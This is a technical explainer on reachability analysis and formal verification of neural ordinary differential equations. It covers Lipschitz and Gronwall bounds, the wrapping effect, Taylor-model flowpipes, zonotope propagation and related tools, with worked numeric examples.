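# Reachability Analysis and Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations

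## What a neural ODE computes and what it means to verify one

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a machine-learning model whose output is the solution of a differential equation. A conventional neural network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. In a neural ODE, the network instead computes the rate of change of any given state, meaning the direction and speed at which it moves. A numerical integrator starts at the input and follows these rates for a set time, and the state it reaches is the output.

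Verifying a neural ODE means proving a property of every path that starts in a given region, for instance that no path leaves a safe range. The region holds infinitely many starting points, so test runs alone cannot prove such a property. Most of the techniques come from reachability analysis, the branch of control theory and computer science that computes which states a dynamical system can reach.

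### The model and its uses

Write x(t) for the state at time t, a list of n numbers. A neural ODE is the equation

x'(t) = f(x(t), t), with x(0) = the input,

where f is a neural network whose weights come from training. The function f is the vector field, since it attaches an arrow to every point of the state space. The model's output is x(T), the state at a chosen final time T. The function that takes a starting state to the exact state at time t is the flow map, so an idealised neural ODE computes the flow map at time T. In practice an ordinary network often prepares the input and another reads off the answer.

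Current work on neural ODEs dates from *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018), which starts from residual networks. Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to the state, h(k+1) = h(k) + f(h(k)). This update is also a step of length one in Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation. As layers are added and the steps shrink, the stack of layers becomes a differential equation in the limit. Chen and colleagues replaced six residual blocks of a small image classifier with a single ODE solve. The new model's test error on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, was 0.42%, against 0.41% for the residual network. Kidger (2022), in *On Neural Differential Equations*, traces the basic idea back to the 1990s and cites a 1992 model that learned the dynamics of a chemical reaction.

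In a neural ODE, a neural network defines the differential equation and a solver finds the solution. Newcomers often confuse this with a physics-informed neural network, which approximates the solution of an equation known beforehand.

Neural ODEs suit time series because a continuous path has a value at every instant, so the data need not arrive at regular intervals. When Chen and colleagues gave their model 30 irregularly spaced points from each of a set of noisy spirals, its prediction error was 0.164, against 0.394 for a recurrent network. Scientists also use neural ODEs as learned models of real systems. Kidger describes adding small neural correction terms to the classical predator–prey equations, and *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Modeling Socio-Economic Dynamics* (2026) treats quantities such as the share of households living in concrete buildings as a state that evolves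 in time. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (Böttcher, 2025) uses neural ODEs to generate the inputs that steer a system towards a target.

Kidger advises that continuous-time models gain little in image classification and that standard residual networks are easier to work with. Image classifiers are still a common test bed for verification, mostly because the property to prove is easy to state.

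The properties to verify depend on how the neural ODE is used. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau et al., 2022) distinguishes models that replace a stack of layers from models of a process in time. When the model replaces layers, training fixes the time horizon T, typically at 1, and only the end state matters. When it models a process in time, the user chooses T, and the intermediate states matter too.

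### When the flow is well defined

None of this makes sense unless each input leads to exactly one path. The usual condition is that f is Lipschitz in the state: there is a constant L such that

‖f(x, t) − f(y, t)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for all states x and y and all times t. In words, the arrows at two nearby points can't differ by more than L times the distance between the points. If f is also continuous in time, Picard's existence theorem gives one and only one solution from every starting state. Chen and colleagues point out that a network with finite weights meets the condition if its activation functions are Lipschitz, as tanh and ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) both are.

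The equation x' = x² has no global Lipschitz constant, because the slope of x² grows without limit. With x(0) = 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1, so there is no state at time 1 to make a claim about.

Because solutions are unique, trajectories cannot cross, and several verification methods rely on this. *Augmented Neural ODEs* (Dupont, Doucet and Teh, 2019) gives a short proof. If two paths with different starting points met at some time, solving the equation backwards from the meeting point would lead both to the same starting point, which is a contradiction. The flow map is therefore one-to-one, and it is continuous in both directions. For example, no flow on a line can send −1 to 1 and 1 to −1, since the two paths would have to pass through each other. The paper's remedy is to add dimensions in which paths can go around one another. These properties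 also imply that the flow maps the boundary of a starting region exactly onto the boundary of its image, which is useful for verification.

### A running example

The smallest interesting neural ODE has one state and one tanh unit:

x' = −tanh(x), with x(0) anywhere in [0.4, 0.6].

Every path slides towards zero. Unlike almost any trained model, this one has an exact solution. Multiply both sides by cosh(x): the left side becomes the time derivative of sinh(x), the right side becomes −sinh(x), and so

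sinh x(t) = e^(−t) sinh x(0).

Starting from 0.4, the state at t = 1 is about 0.151, and starting from 0.6, it is about 0.232. Trajectories on a line cannot cross, so every trajectory that starts between 0.4 and 0.6 ends between those two values. Two trajectories are therefore enough to find the exact set of final states for infinitely many inputs. At t = 1 the states fill the interval [0.151, 0.232], which is about 0.08 wide, down from 0.2 at the start.

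That trick works only in one dimension. In the plane, following the four corners of a square reveals little about where its edges go, because the edges can bend.

### Reachable sets, properties and proofs

The interval [0.4, 0.6] is the initial set, the set of starting states for which a claim must hold. The reachable set at time t is the set of all states that trajectories from the initial set occupy at that time. At t = 1 it is [0.151, 0.232]. The reachable tube is the union of the reachable sets over a time interval. From t = 0 to t = 1, the tube in this example is [0.151, 0.6].

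The reachable set of a trained network has no formula, so methods compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set but may also contain other points. If the over-approximation lies inside the safe region, so does the reachable set, which proves safety. If part of the over-approximation lies outside, the check is inconclusive, because that part may contain a real trajectory or only the extra points.

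*TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026), a verification toolbox for neural ODEs, first simulates sample points to look for a counterexample, and one unsafe trajectory is enough for it to return FALSIFIED. It returns SAFE if an over-approximation of the reachable set fits inside the safe set. If it finds neither within the time and effort allowed, it returns UNKNOWN.

Two properties account for most of the literature:

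- **Staying in a safe set.** Every trajectory from the initial set ends in a given region, or remains in it throughout. A claim about the end needs the reachable set at T, and a claim about the whole journey needs the tube.
- **Keeping the same class.** The initial set is an input together with all its small perturbations. Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, define a classifier as robust at an input x if it predicts the same class for every x̃ with ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ε, where ε sets the size of the perturbation.

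The class property is a kind of safe-set property. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so "the answer stays 7" means that the score for 7 exceeds each of the other nine. Each comparison divides the output space in two along a flat boundary, and the safe set is the region where all nine comparisons hold.

Testing has already misled people about this second property. Several groups reported that neural ODEs inherently resist adversarial perturbations (small input changes designed to cause errors). According to Zeqiri and colleagues, Huang and co-workers found in 2020 that much of this resistance vanished under stronger attacks. They suggested that the numerical solver had obscured the gradients on which the weaker attacks depend. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, while a proof does not depend on the strength of the attacks tried.

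A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues apply the idea to sets. They call a computed set sound if it contains the model's output for every allowed input, and complete if it also contains no other points. By that standard their own method is sound and incomplete, as are most methods for neural ODEs. For verdicts, completeness means always reaching the right answer, which is not always possible. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that, for one class of neural ODEs in only five dimensions, no algorithm can always tell whether a discretised trajectory will ever enter a target region when there is no time limit.

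### No stack of layers to bound

Verifiers for conventional networks are well developed, but they can't be applied directly to neural ODEs. The most common kind starts with lower and upper bounds on each input and uses them to compute bounds on each neuron in the first layer, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the output. Each layer is a known, fixed operation, and the analysis ends after the last one.

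A neural ODE has no last layer in this sense. Chen and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to define its depth. The nearest equivalent is the number of times the solver evaluates f, which varies with the input. Most implementations use an adaptive solver, which estimates its error at each step and uses that estimate to set the length of the next step. Two inputs from the same initial set can therefore take different numbers of steps and stop at different intermediate times. Over a whole set of inputs, the possible step lengths form a continuous range, which existing verifiers cannot handle, according to Zeqiri and colleagues.

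Fixing the solver's step length and treating each step as a layer gives a finite network that standard verification tools can handle. A proof about this network covers the solver's output but does not bound its error relative to the exact flow. Most methods designed for neural ODEs instead bound the flow itself by enclosing the trajectories over successive short time intervals.

### The wrapping effect

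Computers need simple shapes to represent reachable sets, and the simplest is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Real reachable sets rotate and bend, so each step must enclose the set in a new box, which includes points that no trajectory reaches. The next step starts from the whole box, including those points, so the excess can build up. This problem predates neural networks. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) notes that the computed set may grow exponentially with the number of steps while the exact set stays bounded and small.

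Moore gave the classic illustration, and *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) works through the numbers. The system x' = y, y' = −x rotates the plane about the origin. After an upright square of side 0.1 rotates by 45 degrees, it stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has side 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141. Rotating that box by another 45 degrees and enclosing it in a new upright box gives a side of 0.2. After eight such steps, one full turn, the true square is back where it started with side 0.1, but the box has side 1.6, 16 times too wide.

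Shorter steps make the box grow more. Rotating a square by an angle θ (up to 90 degrees) and boxing the result multiplies its side by cos θ + sin θ. With sixteen steps of 22.5 degrees, the factor for a full turn is about 72, and as the steps shrink towards zero it approaches e^(2π), roughly 535. Better numerical precision does not help, because boxing causes this growth even in exact arithmetic.

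A shape that can turn with the set does help. Zhang and Yap covered the rotating square with small boxes, to a fixed tolerance, at nine moments during one revolution. When their method re-boxed the set at every internal step, the cover needed more and more boxes over time. With Lohner's propagation scheme, which tracks the set's orientation, it needed 85 boxes at all nine moments.

Convex enclosures can add slack even without wrapping. In another example that Zhang and Yap revisit, x' = 0 and y' = x², the initial set is the segment from −1 to 1 on the x-axis. By t = 1 the flow has bent it into the arc y = x². Any convex shape that contains the arc must also contain (0, 1), the midpoint between its ends, which is about 0.62 from the nearest reachable state (measured by the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps). Even a perfect solver would have this excess if it enclosed the arc in a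 convex shape. A union of many small boxes avoids it, but takes 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 for a tolerance of 0.02.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) overstates the problem when it claims that the wrapping effect prevents the practical use of deterministic methods, meaning those whose enclosures hold with certainty. The paper's own comparison of tools lists four deterministic ones that are free of the effect.

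### What a Lipschitz constant alone can prove

There is one enclosure that involves no re-boxing at all, and it needs only the constant L from the condition above. The gap between two trajectories can grow no faster than L times its current size. Gronwall's lemma turns this into a bound for any later time:

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ e^(Lt) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖.

This already gives a sound verifier. It follows the trajectory from the centre of the initial set and draws a ball around the end point, with radius e^(LT) times the initial radius. No trajectory from the initial set can end outside this ball.

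For the running example, L = 1 because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. The centre moves from 0.5 to about 0.191 at t = 1, and the radius grows from 0.1 to 0.1 × e, or about 0.272. The resulting enclosure, [−0.081, 0.462], has a width of 0.54, whereas the true reachable set, [0.151, 0.232], has a width of 0.08. The property x(1) > 0.1 holds, but this method can't prove it because the enclosure includes values below 0.1.

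L measures how strongly f varies but not in which direction. The constant 1 is equally correct for x' = x, where the gap between two trajectories grows by a factor of e in one unit of time. In the running example the arrows push neighbouring paths together, but the bound still allows the same growth. The bound is much looser for trained networks. A common way to estimate L is to multiply the norms of the weight matrices, and a value of 10 would not be unusual. Over one unit of time, that allows the gap to grow by a factor of about 22,000.

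The method can still prove the property if we cut [0.4, 0.6] into five equal pieces and treat each one separately. The lowest piece, [0.40, 0.44], has centre 0.42 and radius 0.02, which gives a lower bound of about 0.104 at t = 1. The other pieces lie higher, so the property holds for all five, and hence for the whole initial set. Four pieces would not have been enough. This splitting, called refinement, improves nearly any method, but dividing each axis into five gives 25 pieces in two dimensions and almost ten million in ten. Zhang and Yap prove a bound of the same form for their own algorithm: the number of pieces grows like (2w e^μ / ε)^n, where w is the width of the initial box, ε the tolerance, n the dimension, and μ a bound on how fast trajectories separate. Unlike L, μ can be negative when trajectories converge. A better estimate of the separation rate reduces the base of this formula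 but not the exponent n, and it requires knowing more about f than its Lipschitz constant.

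## Interval and Taylor-model flowpipes

A Lipschitz constant is one number for a whole region and time span. Flowpipe methods get tighter bounds by cutting time into short steps. At each step they find a small, rough region that contains the trajectories, bound f and its derivatives over it, and compute a set that contains every state at the end of the step. The next step starts from this set. Together, these sets form the flowpipe, which contains the reachable tube.

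### One validated step

An ordinary solver estimates the error of each step or ignores it, but a validated solver must bound it. The error depends on where the trajectory goes during the step, which is also what the analysis must determine. Validated solvers therefore guess a region and then check that it contains the trajectory.

Let X0 be the current set, h the step length, and B a box that should contain every trajectory from X0 for the next h units of time. The Picard test asks whether

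X0 + [0, h] · f(B) ⊆ B,

where f(B) is an interval (or a box) that contains every value of f on B. The left side holds every point that a trajectory can reach in time h while its velocity stays within f(B). The proof uses the Picard operator, which takes a candidate path g and returns the path x0 + ∫ f(g(s)) ds. A solution is a path that the operator leaves unchanged. If the test passes, the operator turns every path inside B into another path inside B. Because f is Lipschitz, applying the operator repeatedly converges to the solution, so the solution lies in B too.

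In the running example, take h = 0.1 and B = [0.3, 0.6]. On this box −tanh(x) lies between −0.537 and −0.291, so the displacement during the step lies between −0.054 and 0. Adding this range to [0.4, 0.6] gives [0.346, 0.6], which fits inside B, so the test passes.

The test can fail even where the solution exists. For x' = x² with x(0) = 1 and step length h, a box with upper end b passes only if 1 + hb² ≤ b. No b satisfies this once h exceeds 1/4, although the solution exists until t = 1, so the analysis has to take shorter steps. If f is a network with a tanh hidden layer and a linear output layer, it is bounded, so some box passes at any step length, though that box may be too large to be useful.

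B is only a rough enclosure. A Taylor expansion in time sharpens it:

x(h) = x0 + h f(x0) + (h²/2) x''(τ),

for some unknown time τ within the step. (With several states, each has its own τ.) The trajectory is inside B at time τ, so bounding x'' over B bounds the last term, the remainder. For the running example, x'' = tanh(x)(1 − tanh²(x)), which lies between 0.267 and 0.382 on B. The remainder is therefore between 0.0013 and 0.0019.

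The remaining expression is x0 − 0.1 tanh(x0) for x0 in [0.4, 0.6]. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and adds the bounds. With the remainder, the result is about [0.348, 0.564], which is 0.216 wide, while the starting interval was 0.2 wide. The set should have shrunk, but it grew because x0 appears twice and interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as unrelated. The upper end therefore combines the position 0.6 with the slower drift at 0.4. Ten such steps give about [−0.05, 0.43] at t = 1, hardly better than the single ball from Gronwall's lemma.

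Keeping the dependence on x0 removes nearly all of this excess. The function x0 − 0.1 tanh(x0) is increasing, so its minimum is at 0.4 and its maximum is at 0.6. Adding the remainder gives about [0.363, 0.548], and the exact set is [0.3636, 0.5482]. After ten such steps, the enclosure is roughly [0.15, 0.23]. This proves x(1) > 0.1 without splitting the initial set, whereas the Lipschitz method had to split it into five pieces.

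More terms in the expansion make the remainder smaller. If the step also computes x''(x0) and bounds x''' over B, the width of the remainder falls from about 0.0006 to 0.00004. But the extra terms require higher derivatives of f, which take more computation as the number of states grows. For this reason, Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2019) tried to keep the order low in *Under the Hood of a Stand-Alone Lagrangian Reachability Tool*, with neural networks in mind as an eventual application. Their tool reproduced tight results on three benchmark models, but its bounds blew up on the others. They noted that established tools seem to blow up similarly when restricted to low orders, and concluded that they would have to raise the order.

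### Taylor models

The running example allowed a shortcut, since an increasing function of one variable takes its extremes at the ends. With several states there is no such shortcut, and the analysis needs a representation that carries the dependence on the initial state explicitly. A Taylor model does this. It is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial and I an interval, and it encloses a function g over a domain D if

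g(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

Write the initial state of the running example as x(0) = 0.5 + 0.1s, with s between −1 and 1. Expanding tanh to first order around 0.5 and bounding the rest gives a Taylor model for the state after one step:

x(0.1) ∈ 0.45379 + 0.09214 s + [0.0013, 0.0023].

The interval is about 0.001 wide, while the whole set is about 0.185 wide. The rest is a formula that relates each final state to its initial state.

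*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) separates methods that enclose only the range of the reachable states from methods that enclose the flow map as a function. Interval Taylor series, which are polynomials in time with interval coefficients, are range methods, while Taylor models enclose the function. No convex shape can tightly enclose the arc of the earlier system x' = 0, y' = x², but the system's Taylor model, (x0, y0 + x0² t) with zero remainder, describes the arc exactly.

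Arithmetic on Taylor models is simple. To add two of them, add the polynomials and add the intervals. The product of (p1, I1) and (p2, I2) has the polynomial p1·p2 and the interval

B(p2)·I1 + B(p1)·I2 + I1·I2,

where B(p) is an interval that contains the range of p. Multiplication raises the degree, so after each product the method removes all terms above a chosen order k and adds their range to the interval. The result is still sound, but whatever moves into the interval loses its connection to the initial state.

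Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, use this arithmetic to enclose a flow map that nobody can write down. Their illustration is x' = 1 + x² with x(0) in [0, 1/2]. Start from the constant path x0, apply the Picard operator, and drop terms above degree 4:

- start: x0
- first pass: x0 + t + x0² t
- second pass: x0 + t + x0² t + x0 t² + t³/3

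A third pass leaves the polynomial unchanged, so this is p. The method has not yet bounded the error of p, and does so by another guess and check. It guesses the interval I = [−1, 1], applies the Picard operator to p + I, and bounds the difference between the result and p. Over a step of length 0.2, the difference lies in [−0.6, 0.82]. This interval is inside [−1, 1], which proves that both p + [−1, 1] and p + [−0.6, 0.82] contain the flow map. If it had not fitted, the method would have widened the guess and tried again. This is the same Picard test as before, applied to a tube around a polynomial instead of a box.

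The first interval that passes is usually wider than necessary. In this example, the true error of p, measured against the exact solution tan(t + arctan x0), is below 0.01. The method feeds the smaller interval back into the operator, which shrinks it further, and repeats this until the improvement is negligible.

These steps are the core of Flow\*, the tool that grew out of this work. For each time step, it computes the polynomial, validates a remainder, substitutes the Taylor model of the current set into the result, and lowers the order to keep the degree from growing. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan add automatic selection of the step size and polynomial order in *Flow\**. JuliaReach, a toolbox written in Julia, also builds Taylor-model flowpipes for nonlinear equations.

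The last step is to compare p + I with the safe set, but the exact range of a polynomial in many variables is hard to compute. Tools usually bound the range with interval arithmetic, which brings back some of the slack. Because the Taylor model is still available, a checker can tighten the bound by splitting the domain of s and bounding the polynomial on each piece, without integrating the equation again.

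### Keeping the remainder from wrapping

The polynomial part of a Taylor model bends and rotates with the flow. The remainder is an axis-aligned box, and each step transforms it and encloses the result in a new box, so it accumulates wrapping error. Over a long horizon the remainder can come to dominate the set, and Taylor-model arithmetic then behaves like interval arithmetic but takes more computation.

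The classic remedy is Lohner's QR method, the propagation scheme that kept Zhang and Yap's rotating square at 85 boxes. It stores an error e as e = Q r, where Q is a rotation and r lies in a box, so the box can face any direction. If one step of the flow multiplies small errors by a matrix J, the derivative of the flow map with respect to the state, the new error is J Q r. The method factors JQ into Q'R, where Q' is again a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and R is upper triangular. Q' becomes the new frame, and the new box must contain R r plus any errors added by the step.

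If the flow is a pure rotation, R is the identity and the box doesn't grow, so the 16-fold growth of the rotating square disappears. If the flow also shears the set, R has entries off the diagonal and some growth remains. The method reduces this growth by sorting the columns of JQ before factoring, so that the first axis of the new frame follows the longest edge of the set. The method uses a rotation as the frame because a rotation is always safe to invert. Using JQ itself would avoid growth from shear, but when the flow squeezes the set almost flat in one direction, as happens when trajectories converge, JQ is nearly singular and inverting it magnifies every new error.

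Preconditioning applies the same idea to a whole Taylor model. *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues) writes the model as c + M s + N(s) + I, with constant c, linear part M s, higher-order terms N(s) and remainder I, and factors M = QR. The next operation can then be done in the frame Q, where the set lies nearly along the axes. Taking Q from the linear part makes sense because s runs between −1 and 1, so the linear terms usually account for most of the set's extent.

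Shrink wrapping instead removes the interval remainder by enlarging the polynomial to cover it. In the running example, 0.45379 + 0.09214 s + [0.0013, 0.0023] becomes 0.45559 + 0.09264 s with no remainder. The set is no larger here, but s no longer identifies the exact initial state, and in several dimensions the set usually grows a little. Verisig 2.0 therefore applies shrink wrapping only when the remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1% of the Taylor model's total range.

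The third device, symbolic remainders, postpones the boxing. The method stores I and the matrix J separately and multiplies the matrices across steps, instead of replacing J·I with a box after each step. For eight turns of 45 degrees, the product is the identity, so the error box comes back unchanged. The method must update every matrix in a growing list at each step, so the total computation grows with the square of the list's length.

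A rigorous enclosure also needs careful rounding, because computer arithmetic can round a lower bound up. *TERA* (Iraky and Sogokon, 2026) presents an open-source Python tool that combines Taylor models, shrink wrapping and correctly rounded arithmetic. On a biochemical model with seven states, described by a short list of polynomial equations, the tool enclosed the flow over 20 units of time in 13 seconds. Support for neural networks is among the tool's long-term goals.

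### When f is a neural network

The method so far applies to any smooth f, including a tanh network. The expansion needs derivatives of f along the flow, which the chain rule gives layer by layer. Because tanh'(z) = 1 − tanh²(z), each neuron's slope can be computed from its output.

The same identity can turn a tanh network into a polynomial system. Take f(x) = V tanh(Wx + b), with one hidden layer, and introduce an auxiliary variable for each hidden neuron, u = tanh(Wx + b). The chain rule gives

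x' = V u, and uᵢ' = (1 − uᵢ²)(W V u)ᵢ.

The differential equations no longer contain tanh, and all are now polynomial with degree at most three. For the running example, the system is x' = −u, u' = u³ − u, with u(0) = tanh(x(0)). Tools that accept only polynomial equations can now handle the network, but the analysis must preserve the link between x(0) and u(0), for instance with a Taylor model of u(0) in terms of x(0). If it treats [0.4, 0.6] for x(0) and [0.380, 0.537] for u(0) as independent intervals, the first step again gives [0.348, 0.564] for x.

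The rewritten system also grows quickly. A hidden layer of 100 neurons adds 100 variables, and each of their equations can have 200 terms. A second hidden layer of the same width raises the degree to five, and the equation for one of its neurons can have 20,200 terms. In *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues started from a related idea. The sigmoid and tanh each solve a quadratic differential equation, so they could convert a network into a hybrid system (one that mixes continuous motion with discrete jumps) and analyse it with existing tools. To improve scalability, they then replaced the exact sigmoid with a Taylor series and an error bound.

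Later tools pass Taylor models through the network directly. For each neuron, they compute a weighted sum of the inputs, which is exact for the polynomial part, and compose it with a Taylor model of the activation function. The polynomials remain functions of the initial state and time, so a wider network adds polynomials but no variables. Wider networks still take longer to verify. On one benchmark, Verisig 2.0 took 52 seconds on a single core for a controller with two layers of 16 neurons, and 4,311 seconds for one with two layers of 200.

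The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of states and the order. A full polynomial of degree 4 in the initial state and time has 35 coefficients for two states, 2,380 for twelve and 341,055 for fifty, and each state needs its own polynomial. The degree also grows with network depth. Composing cubics gives degree 9 after two layers and 27 after three, so the method has to truncate at every layer and move the excess into the remainder. Each multiplication scales the old remainder by the range of a polynomial, so the remainder can become very large inside the network before the first time step is complete.

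Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, measured how much the remedies help. They analysed a simulated quadrotor with twelve states, controlled by a sigmoid network with three layers of 64 neurons, over 50 control steps. Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours for the first three steps, and at the fourth its remainders reached 10¹⁵. In POLAR, with an initial set of radius 0.1 and polynomials of order 2, plain Taylor models failed, while symbolic remainders kept the final remainder to 0.0023. At radius 0.4, the only tested combination that finished used order 4, symbolic remainders and the alternative polynomials described below, and it took 1,271 seconds. The running time rose steeply with the size of the initial set, more so than with the size of the network, because a larger set needs more polynomial terms to track how each state depends on its initial value.

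### ReLU kinks and steep gates

These methods assume that f is smooth, but a ReLU network is not. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so ReLU has no Taylor expansion there. When a trajectory of x' = f(x) crosses such a kink, its velocity stays continuous but its acceleration jumps. The Picard test still works because it uses only values of f. An Euler step with a remainder also works because the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. Higher-order methods lose their advantage on any step where some trajectory crosses a kink.

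POLAR also allows Bernstein polynomials, which use values of the function at evenly spaced points across an interval and so need no derivatives. Because ReLU is convex, its Bernstein polynomial lies on or above it everywhere, and Huang and colleagues prove that the largest gap is at the kink. On [−1, 1] the polynomial of degree 2 is (x + 1)²/4, and the gap at zero is 0.25. At degree 4 the gap is still 0.1875, so raising the degree reduces it slowly. In a neural ODE this gap is an error in f itself. Each step of length h adds h times the gap to the remainder, so shorter steps don't reduce the total over a fixed time span. A smaller initial set does help, because fewer neurons then have inputs on both sides of zero.

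Smooth activation functions have a milder version of the same trouble. In the complex plane, tanh goes to infinity at ±iπ/2, and a Taylor series converges only up to the nearest such point. In the running example, the radius of convergence about the centre 0.5 is 1.65, and the set extends only 0.1 from the centre. For a neuron tanh(20x), which is nearly a step function, the radius about x = 0 is only 0.079, so no Taylor polynomial about that point, of any degree, can be accurate over the whole interval [−0.1, 0.1].

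In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove that this distance limits the size of the sets that Taylor-based methods can handle. Chebyshev polynomials, which fit a function across a whole interval at once, have no such limit. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1] at degree 10, their Taylor enclosure was 30 million times as wide as the true range, and their Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times as wide. The advantage depends on the degree. In their measurements, the Chebyshev method exceeded the Taylor limit only at about degree 20, while POLAR's quadrotor tests used degrees 2 to 4. Their certificates cover a discretised system, and extending them to the continuous flow requires a further error bound at each step. A set that is too wide can instead be split.

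### From neural controllers to learned vector fields

Verisig 2.0, POLAR and most related tools analyse a physical system with known equations, such as a car or a quadrotor, that is steered by a neural network. The network reads the state at fixed moments and its output stays constant until the next reading, so the tool bounds the network's output once per control period and then integrates a simple equation. In a neural ODE, the network itself defines the differential equation, so the analysis must bound it at every integration step, often several times while validating the remainder. The same techniques also work for neural ODEs, but the computation needed for each pass through the network matters much more.

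In *RINO*, Goubault and Putot found that smaller time steps did not necessarily improve precision, because their method then simplifies the set more often. The method uses Taylor expansions in time and evaluates the coefficients with zonotopes, which are shapes built from a centre and a sum of line segments. RINO was at least ten times faster than Verisig 2.0 at generally comparable precision. It can also compute inner approximations, which are sets that contain only reachable states. On one benchmark, the outer approximation showed that the first state variable ended within [0.022, 0.048], and the inner approximation proved that it can reach every value in [0.029, 0.042]. The difference between the two intervals shows how much of the outer one may be unreachable.

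Another way to reduce the computation spent on the network is to bound it with one technique and the differential equation with another. For neural controllers, JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the physical system. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, observe that both are precise on their own but hard to combine, because each conversion between them can lose the link between the current state and the initial one. They use zonotopes with a special structure that can be converted soundly to Taylor models and back.

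General-purpose flowpipe tools can be run on neural ODEs, but they are awkward to use. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that Flow\* requires a separate equation for each state and does not support matrix products, so they had to expand the network into explicit formulas.

The most direct recent attempt comes from robotics. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, present DiffReach, a tool that allows the controller, the dynamics or both to be neural networks. Instead of high-order polynomials, it uses models of the form c + Az + I, sometimes with a limited quadratic term, where z holds the initial state and time. These models grow with the square of the number of states, and their fixed shape suits a graphics processor. DiffReach handles the network with CROWN, a verification method that works backwards from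 the output to find linear upper and lower bounds. It forces both bounds to have the same slope, so the gap between them is an interval and the result is again a linear Taylor model that keeps its dependence on z.

On a quadrotor with known equations, this gave much tighter sets than a tool based on interval propagation, which returned infinite volumes in up to 95% of runs. DiffReach also computed 100 steps for a coupled swarm of six quadrotors, with 72 states, in 0.2 seconds. Its bounds on position were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled trajectories. The learned vector fields in the experiments were smaller. The neural ODE for pushing a T-shaped object had five states and two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

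Long horizons are still difficult. On a quadrotor with a neural controller, over horizons up to five times longer than in the main tests, 42% of the continuous-time runs ended with infinite volumes. Splitting the three orientation angles into eight combinations cut this to 24%. Among the runs that stayed finite, the median volume at the longest horizon fell from 18.6 to 6.2 times that of the sampled set. How well a flowpipe works on a neural ODE also depends partly on how the vector field was trained. When Shen and Chou trained networks with a penalty on the size of the computed sets, the sets became substantially tighter and the networks slightly less accurate.

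## Zonotope and star-set propagation

Lohner's method stores a box and its orientation. Zonotopes do not need a single coordinate frame for all sources of uncertainty because they store a separate direction for each one. Most deterministic tools that accept neural ODEs use zonotopes at some point in the calculation.

### Zonotope arithmetic

A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g1, …, gh, its generators:

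Z = { c + β1 g1 + … + βh gh, with every βi between −1 and 1 }.

Each generator defines a line segment, and the zonotope contains every point obtained by adding one point from each segment to the centre. Two generators in the plane give a parallelogram and three give a hexagon. A box is a zonotope whose generators lie along the axes. Every zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre.

Reachability analysis relies mainly on two operations, linear maps and Minkowski sums, and zonotopes handle both exactly. Applying a matrix M to a zonotope multiplies its centre and each of its generators by M. The Minkowski sum of two sets is the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. For two zonotopes, it is computed by adding the centres and joining the lists of generators.

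The rotating square of side 0.1 has generators (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05). A 45-degree turn maps them to (0.035, −0.035) and (0.035, 0.035), which describe the tilted square exactly. Each later turn acts on the generators rather than on a box around the square, so after eight turns they return to their starting values, without the 16-fold growth caused by boxing the square at every turn.

Zonotopes are also compact. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, note that they usually take far less storage than the same shape written as a list of corners or faces. A zonotope with 20 generators in five dimensions takes 105 numbers, yet it can have 4,845 pairs of parallel faces. No tool needs to list those faces to check a property, because the largest value of a linear expression ℓ·x over the zonotope is

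ℓ·c + |ℓ·g1| + … + |ℓ·gh|.

If ℓ points along an axis, the formula gives a side of the tightest box around the set.

### Linear blocks

Some neural ODE blocks have a vector field without an activation function, x' = Ax + b. Their solution has a formula:

x(t) = e^(At) x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(As) b ds.

Here e^(At) is the matrix exponential I + At + (At)²/2 + …, and the integral is the same for every starting state. The flow map therefore multiplies the starting state by a matrix and adds a constant vector. One matrix exponential, evaluated at the final time T, maps the whole initial set to that time with no time steps and no remainder term. A large initial set takes no more computation than a small one. For verification, the block is equivalent to one ordinary layer with weight matrix e^(AT).

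Take x1' = x2 and x2' = 0, with x(0) in the box [1, 3] × [−1, 1]. At t = 1, the matrix exponential adds x2 to x1, so the centre (2, 0) stays in place and the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1). The exact image is a parallelogram with corners (4, 1), (2, 1), (0, −1) and (2, −1) and area 4. The tightest axis-aligned box around it, [0, 4] × [−1, 1], has area 8.

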